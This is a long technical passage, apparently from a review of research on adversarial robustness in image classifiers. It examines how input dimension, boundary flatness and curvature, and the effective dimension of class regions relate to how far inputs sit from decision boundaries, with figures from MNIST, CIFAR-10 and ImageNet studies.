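In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) turn the objection into a necessary condition and a sufficient condition. They scale the inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1 and measure changes in the ℓ2 norm.

The necessary condition is that at least one class occupies a tiny volume. If some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ at size ε, then some class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region of volume at most

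C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of all inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the region fills at most about 10⁻¹³³ of C. An input with a radius above ε must lie deeper than ε inside its class's region, and in high dimensions almost all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Even a ball of radius 1 keeps only (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume when its surface moves inwards by ε.

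A tiny volume isn't sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. The sufficient condition therefore also requires separation:

- Each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in a region of its own.
- At most γ of each class's probability lies within 2ε of any other class's region.

A classifier that assigns every point within ε of a class's region to that class, after resolving any overlaps, then has a robust accuracy of at least 1 − δ − γ against perturbations of size up to ε.

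Pal and colleagues also give an example on a high-dimensional sphere where the earlier limits guarantee nothing. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P and is densest at P, while the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Nearly all of the second class is close to the equator, about 1.57 from P along the surface. A boundary 0.8 from P therefore gives the whole first class and nearly all of the second a radius of about 0.7 or more, in any high dimension.

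Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' estimates are consistent with the necessary condition, but they didn't test the separation, which they consider generally intractable to check for real images. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in standard datasets, and their results suggest that the separation holds there, at least among the collected images. Neither condition ensures that training finds the robust classifier. Salvatore and colleagues report that the regions ordinary ImageNet networks assign to a class have a far higher dimension than the regions people would assign to it.

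### Gradients that grow with the number of inputs

A separate argument concerns the network rather than the data. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard architectures, the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient before training grows as √n, where n is the input dimension. The gradient's ℓ2 norm stays about the same as n grows, so each of its n entries is about 1/√n in size, and their absolute values add up to about √n.

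The first-order estimate of the ℓ∞ radius is the margin divided by the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Because this norm grows as √n, the radius should shrink as 1/√n if the margin stays the same. ImageNet inputs have 49 times as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 inputs, so the radius would be one-seventh as large. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) predicted a faster decline, as 1/n, because they held the average size of the weights fixed as n grew.

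The estimated ℓ2 radius doesn't shrink in this way, which agrees with De Palma and colleagues' lower bound for random networks.

The proof covers only untrained networks, but Shafahi and colleagues found a similar effect in trained ones. They enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. With ordinary training, networks were much easier to fool on the larger images, even when the changes were measured in ℓ2.

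### Why enlarging an image need not reduce the radius

Enlarged digits contain no new information, so the data can't be the reason for the smaller radius. Shafahi and colleagues prove that the best achievable ℓ2 robustness on the enlarged images is exactly b times that on the originals. Averaging each b × b block and passing the small image to the original network, for example, achieves this. Each pixel in a block then has 1/b² of the original pixel's gradient. The gradient's ℓ1 norm stays the same and its ℓ2 norm falls by a factor of b, so the ℓ∞ radius stays the same and the ℓ2 radius grows by a factor of b.

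Compared with this solution, a network whose ℓ1 gradient norm grows as √n has a robustness radius smaller by a factor of b in both norms. Training can avoid this loss. After adversarial training, networks withstood changes twice as large each time the image width doubled, from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56 and then to 112 by 112. The length of the change that Tanay and Griffin's linear support vector machine withstood also grew nearly in proportion to the width of the digits.

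Shafahi and colleagues then compared two datasets with almost the same dimension, MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 values) and CIFAR-10 (3,072 values). Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class over more of the space and lowers U.

### The same images at four resolutions

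Enlarging digits is an artificial test, because real high-resolution images contain detail that small ones lack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore took large colour images from three datasets and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. This gives between 12,288 and 480,000 values per image, a 39-fold range. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 in 30 classes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

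They used four networks: MobileNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet and the image encoder of CLIP with a small classifier on top. For each, they tested ordinary training, adversarial training and two defences that clean the image first, one by JPEG compression and the other by denoising. Across three datasets and four resolutions, this made 192 trained networks.

For each correctly classified test image, they ran PGD to find the smallest change that caused a misclassification. They then reported the mean squared change per input value (MSE) that was enough to cause misclassification in 90% of the images. The table gives this MSE for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. The last two columns convert it to an ℓ2 length, √(n · MSE), where n is the number of input values.

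| Dataset | MSE, 64 px | MSE, 400 px | Fall in MSE | ℓ2, 64 px | ℓ2, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.000667 | 0.0000432 | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 0.000316 | 0.0000568 | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 0.0000711 | 0.00000308 | 23-fold | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as input dimension increases. This holds for the best network on every dataset when perturbations are measured by mean squared error (MSE), but the ℓ2 norm of the same perturbations increases with dimension.

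The CLIP network with ordinary training shows the contrast at all four resolutions on VegSeed:

| Resolution | Input values | MSE | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 0.00000174 | 0.15 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 0.000000902 | 0.21 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 0.000000366 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 0.000000173 | 0.29 |

The MSE falls tenfold while the ℓ2 length nearly doubles. CLIP's encoder resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so a larger network input can't explain the fall in MSE. One possible cause is that an attacker altering a 64-pixel image can make only coarse changes to the resized version, while a larger image allows finer ones.

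The researchers also tested attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class. On average, these needed 3.5 to 3.8 times the MSE of untargeted attacks at 64 pixels. At 400 pixels the ratio was 2.3 for VegSeed and 2.6 for Food-30, but 3.9 for ResynthDB. The researchers prove that the ratio approaches 1 as n grows if every class region fills at least a fixed share of the cube, but the proof assumes the same limit on density as the untargeted theorem, so it guarantees little for real images.

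These measurements are upper bounds from a single type of attack, and the two cleaning defences may interfere with the attack's gradients. Nine in ten images need no more than the reported change, so the measurements describe the images that are harder to fool. The radius for a typical image could change differently with resolution.

### Whether dimension shrinks the radius

The effect of image size depends on the unit of measurement. The three datasets give 48 combinations of dataset, network and training or defence. When image size increases from 64 to 400 pixels, the ℓ2 length rises in 40 of them, stays the same in one and falls in seven. All seven falls are on ResynthDB, with MobileNet or ResNet-50. The largest is for the adversarially trained MobileNet, from 0.93 to 0.32. These falls may occur because telling image generators apart depends on faint, fine detail that shrinking removes,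 so larger images give the network more fragile features to use.

When n increases 39-fold, the ℓ2 lengths for the most robust networks grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6, which is between the values expected in two simple cases. If the extra pixels were copies of existing ones and the network averaged them, the ℓ2 length would grow by a factor of 6.25 and the MSE would not change. If the network behaved like one with random weights, the ℓ2 length would stay the same and the MSE would fall 39-fold.

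So the claim that a higher dimension shrinks the radius is well supported only when changes are measured per pixel or relative to the image's length. This still matters because a change spread thinly over many pixels may be harder to see. For the unrescaled ℓ2 radius, most of these experiments suggest the opposite. They didn't measure the ℓ∞ radius, which should shrink according to the gradient argument, and an ℓ2 length constrains the ℓ∞ radius too weakly to show whether it does.

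Comparisons between standard datasets can't isolate dimension either. Attacks on ordinary networks give similar median ℓ2 distances for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, despite the 49-fold difference in input size. But in the CLEVER experiments on seven-layer networks, the average attack distance was about one-eighth as long on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, although CIFAR-10 has only four times as many input values. The random-network theory predicts no such drop in ℓ2 distance, so most of the drop probably comes from the images and what the networks learned from them.

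## How much of the space around an input belongs to other classes

The robustness radius depends only on the nearest boundary point. In most random directions, an image classifier's boundary is tens or hundreds of times further away. But searches find the boundary close to the input in dozens of directions at right angles to one another, so the misclassified region is not a single narrow spike.

### Random directions

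Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies a distance r away. A step brings the image closer to the boundary by the step's length times the cosine of the angle between the step and the perpendicular to the boundary. Half of all directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. For a random direction in the other half, the cosine is about 1/√n in n dimensions, so the step must be about √n·r long to reach the boundary.

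Take r = 0.09, the upper bound that attacks gave for the median ℓ2 radius of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. With n = 3,072, the share of random changes that cross a flat boundary at this distance depends on their length as follows:

| Length of the change | Share that cross |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | less than 10⁻²² |
| 1 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 16% |

A random change more than five times as long as the radius therefore practically never alters the prediction.

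Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved the √n rule for linear classifiers. They defined a classifier's tolerance for noise as the length at which 1% of random changes alter the prediction. For a flat boundary in n dimensions, where n is large, this length is about 0.43√n times the radius. They also trained support vector machines to separate 4s from 5s in MNIST and airplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with every image scaled to length 1.

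| Data | Classifier | Average radius | Noise tolerated | Ratio | 0.43√n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | linear | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| MNIST | quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 | 12 |
| MNIST | cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | linear | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 | 24 |

The prediction fits well even for the quadratic and cubic classifiers, whose boundaries can curve. The published radii are given to so few digits that the ratios could be off by up to a fifth.

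The rule changes when the noise and the radius are both in the ℓ∞ norm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) studies noise that shifts each pixel independently by up to a fixed amount. A linear classifier with weights w tolerates such noise up to ‖w‖1/‖w‖2 times its ℓ∞ radius, up to a constant factor. This ratio is √n if all weights have the same size but only 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel, because random noise then moves that pixel almost as far as an attacker would.

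### Random subspaces

An attacker who can combine only a few random directions still needs a much smaller change than random noise does to reach another class. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, considered the smallest such change within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. Projecting the perpendicular from the input to a flat boundary onto this subspace leaves about √(m/n) of its length, so the smallest change that reaches the boundary is about √(n/m) times the radius. When m is 1% of n, this is only about ten times the radius.

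They tested the formula on an MNIST network, a CIFAR-10 network and two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images for each. In subspaces with 1% of the input dimensions, the changes were on average 4% to 10% longer than predicted. These subspaces have about 1,500 dimensions for ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test single random directions.

Another demonstration used a subspace built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". A combination of these words, too faint to see, changed a network's prediction.

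Their proof for curved boundaries allows the boundary to curve only very slightly. At every point, a ball with a radius of at least 5·(n/m) times the robustness radius must fit against the boundary on either side. In a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, that is at least 500 times the robustness radius. For a single direction on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.09, the ball's radius would have to exceed 1,300, while the cube of possible images is 55 from corner to corner. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the √n rule.

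Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard looked at two-dimensional slices of the boundary because they could not measure this curvature directly in so many dimensions. In these slices, the boundary was nearly flat except where the boundaries with different classes met. Franceschi and colleagues need only the weaker condition that the boundary stays between two parallel planes near the image.

### Adversarial examples and errors in noise

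If the boundary is flat, errors in noise reveal how far away it is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the formula

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where μ is the error rate on copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. It is the same formula as the certificate for randomised smoothing. For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, typical noise of this kind has a length of 5.54, more than 20 times as long.

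Ford and colleagues tested whether a flat boundary predicts the distance to the nearest error in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the two values fell close to the predicted line. The networks' adversarial examples are therefore about as close as a flat boundary would put them, given how often the networks fail in noise, and a strange boundary shape isn't needed to explain them.

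For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula puts the boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at it succeeded at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong class succeeded at 0.024, with "indri", a kind of lemur. The robustness radius depends on the nearest wrong class, so the error rate for a single wrong class isn't enough to estimate it.

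The formula can be far off when the boundary is curved. If the image's class fills a ball around it in 3,072 dimensions, the radius can be 5.7 even with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1. For every classifier, at least half of the noisy copies must lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, which is 0.23 in this example. In the ball, the original image is far from any error, but nearly all its noisy copies are close to the surface.

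A single flat boundary also fits the 2013 MNIST results poorly. If the boundary were flat and as far away as the average adversarial change for the two sigmoid networks, accuracy would be about 95% under noise with σ = 1, but it fell to 51%. The true radii may be smaller than the search suggested, and several rival classes can each add errors. The norm of the noise is also about three times that of the image, so the boundary may not be flat on that scale.

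Ford and colleagues found the largest deviation in an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than the formula predicts. Boundaries with several other classes could explain part of this. If nine flat boundaries are equally far away and together cause a 1% error rate, each causes about 0.11%, so the radius is 3.06σ, about a third larger than the 2.33σ for a single boundary.

### Fifty directions that reach the boundary

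Paiton and colleagues kept searching around each of 100 CIFAR-10 images until they had found 50 mutually perpendicular directions that reach the boundary. In each direction, they looked for the shortest change that altered the prediction and kept every pixel between 0 and 1.

The table shows how many images had a boundary further away than each fixed distance along the first, second, fifth and tenth directions, calculated from the accuracies at those distances.

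| Training | ℓ2 distance | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 54 | 66 | 83 | 88 |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 72 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 40 | 60 | 72 | 81 |
| Adversarial | 2 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 19 |

After ordinary training, the median distance is 0.11 in the first direction and about 0.17 in the tenth. After adversarial training, it is 0.84 in the first and about 1.5 in the tenth. The tenth-direction values are interpolated, and in both networks they are less than twice the distance in the first direction.

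If the search were exact, one flat boundary could not produce this pattern, because the first direction would meet the boundary at a right angle and all later ones would run parallel to it. With nine rival classes, flat boundaries could account for at most nine directions, so the boundary would have to bend towards the image in some directions. However, an inexact search could miss the perpendicular and reach the same flat boundary along several slanted directions. This is a real possibility, since DeepFool's changes to CIFAR-10 images often ran almost parallel to the boundary.

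### The test of the pockets hypothesis

Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that adversarial examples occupy small, scattered pockets. If so, an input moved in a direction halfway between two adversarial directions should usually miss both pockets and move much further before the prediction changes.

Paiton and colleagues tested this by drawing 100 random directions within each subspace and locating the boundary along each by binary search. The distances grew smoothly and slowly with the number of dimensions. For one image, the average distance in its 50-dimensional subspace was 0.093. If the subspace contained only one boundary and that boundary were flat, the distance to it along a typical line would be about ten times the shortest distance. For a few images, however, two-dimensional slices showed that the boundary was much further away between the chosen directions than along them.

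These averages leave out directions in which the boundary lies beyond the permitted pixel range, which could be up to 60% of directions for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one. The omitted distances are probably longer, so the true averages may be higher. The problem is worse on MNIST, where most pixels are close to 0 or 1. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of MNIST images, and in six-dimensional subspaces about 90% of sampled directions led outside the range.

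The results are hard to reconcile with the idea that misclassified regions on CIFAR-10 are isolated pockets, because many directions between the chosen ones also lead to a nearby boundary. They don't show how far the misclassified region extends past the boundary, since a thin misclassified shell around the image would give the same distances. In the 2013 experiment, though, larger changes in the same directions still fooled the attacked network.

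A large region within these subspaces can still be a tiny part of the full space. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length in any given 50-dimensional subspace, so random noise seldom reaches the nearby boundary there.

### Curvature of the boundary

Paiton and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary bends. At each boundary point, they computed n − 1 principal curvatures. Each is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in one direction along its surface. If g is the lead of the correct class over its rival, the curvature in a unit direction v along the boundary has size

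|vᵀHv| / ‖∇g‖2

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of g. A flat boundary has zero curvature in every direction. The calculation needs useful second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack, so the researchers used networks with a smoother unit called ELU.

They checked their method on spheres, where every principal curvature should be one divided by the radius, and it was correct to within rounding error. They report that an earlier formula by Poole and colleagues fails this test, but every error they list for it equals 1/(n × radius). Including an extra curvature of zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary would cause exactly this error, so the formula probably gives the right curvatures along the boundary.

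On 50 CIFAR-10 images, the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It bent more near adversarial examples than between pairs of test images, and more within the subspaces the search found than in random ones. This helps reconcile the nearly flat slices seen in 2016 with the many close directions found here, because a boundary can be almost flat in a typical random direction and still bend strongly in the few that bring it near the image.

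Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially in the directions found by the search. Scale may explain part of this. If the boundary around an image kept its shape but grew eight times larger, its curvature would fall to an eighth. The median radius grew about eightfold, so lower curvature alone doesn't show that training changed the boundary's shape.

Adversarial training also tended to widen the mix of classes near each image. Within the 50-dimensional subspaces, the mix became more even for eight of the ten original classes in a ResNet-50 and for six of ten in a WideResNet-70-16.

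The type of training mattered more than the architecture. The two networks had similar boundary distances after ordinary training. After adversarial training, the WideResNet had larger distances than the other network, but this difference was far smaller than the difference between either network and its ordinarily trained version. Both are residual convolutional networks, so the comparison doesn't cover very different designs such as vision transformers. Paiton and colleagues trained each CIFAR-10 network only once, though five training runs on MNIST gave similar distances.

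### The effective dimension of a class region

Salvatore and colleagues studied how widely each class extends through the whole input space. They define the region of a class as all images, natural or not, to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 0.9. To draw a sample from it, they:

1. Start from an image in which every pixel is a random value between 0 and 1.
2. Take a gradient step that raises the log-probability of the class.
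3. Move any pixel that has left the range back to 0 or 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probability exceeds 0.9.

From up to a million samples, they compute the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th principal direction. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.4.

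On CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary WideResNet, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for natural images of a single class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 20 for natural images. A second measure, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images.

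This effective dimension, the participation ratio, measures how evenly the samples spread over the 3,072 dimensions of the images. It differs from the geometric dimension, which is 3,072 for every such region, even in a robust network. The network's scores are continuous, so each region contains small balls of images and therefore has full dimension.

### The ellipsoid formula and the 18 networks

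Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with a high effective dimension fills so much of the space that every image must be close to it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of d dimensions placed at random in a cube of n dimensions. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

(n − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Two random points in the cube differ by an average squared distance of 1/6 in each dimension. The ellipsoid can't reduce this distance in the n − d dimensions it doesn't extend into, which gives the first term. In the other d dimensions, the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that.

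In Salvatore and colleagues' example, the semi-axes range from 6 to 30, so R is about 19. With n = 3,072, the squared distance is about 510 for d = 10 and 470 for d = 250. For d = 3,072, the formula gives 11, but they report about 50. Even a squared distance of 11 means a distance of 3.3, almost 40 times the upper bound of 0.09 for an ordinary network's median radius. The ellipsoid shows why dimension might matter, but it can't explain radii this small.

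They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Networks with higher robust accuracy had class regions of lower effective dimension, and these regions were further from random noise images. The average squared distance was near zero for the highest dimensions and around 600 for the lowest. The dimension also varied between classes within a network. In one network with 43% robust accuracy, it ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. In another with 71%, it was as low as 80, and some samples from the low-dimensional regions were recognisable as horses, dogs and deer. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

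### Whether a high dimension causes a small radius

The correlation doesn't establish that a high effective dimension makes networks fragile. Adversarial training could enlarge the radius and lower the dimension through separate mechanisms. The developers of these 18 networks did not set out to reduce the effective dimension. A direct test would be to train networks with that aim and see whether their radii grow.

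A link between dimension and distance is partly built into the sampling method. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the 3,060 for the ordinary network's samples. A small change is enough to make an ordinary network confident about a noise image, so its samples are still mostly the noise they started from. If the search has to move further, and moves mainly along a limited set of directions, the ratio falls.

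Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP matched closely to the text "a photo of a bedroom", and others that it matched to a meaningless string of letters. Both sets had an effective dimension above 135,000, so here too the measure may depend more on the starting noise than on what the network has learned about bedrooms.

The fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 also makes networks harder to compare. Robust networks usually have confidence below 0.9 on natural images, so the search must reach a higher confidence than is normal for them. This can increase the measured distance even if the decision boundary is no further away.

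Most of the distances are also measured from random noise, while the robustness radius is measured from natural images. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement from natural images for one class, trucks. Across networks, these distances correlated strongly with those from noise and were slightly shorter. But they are distances to where the network confidently predicts one chosen class, and the nearest boundary may belong to another class.

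Tanay and Griffin's artificial problem from 2016 shows that a region of high effective dimension can be far from the images a classifier was built for. The output of their linear classifier depends almost entirely on the brightness of an image's right half. Each class takes up about half of the cube of possible images, so its region has an effective dimension close to the full 10,000. A random noise image is typically about 0.2 from the boundary, because the average brightness of its right half is almost exactly grey, while the images the classifier was built for are about 35 away.
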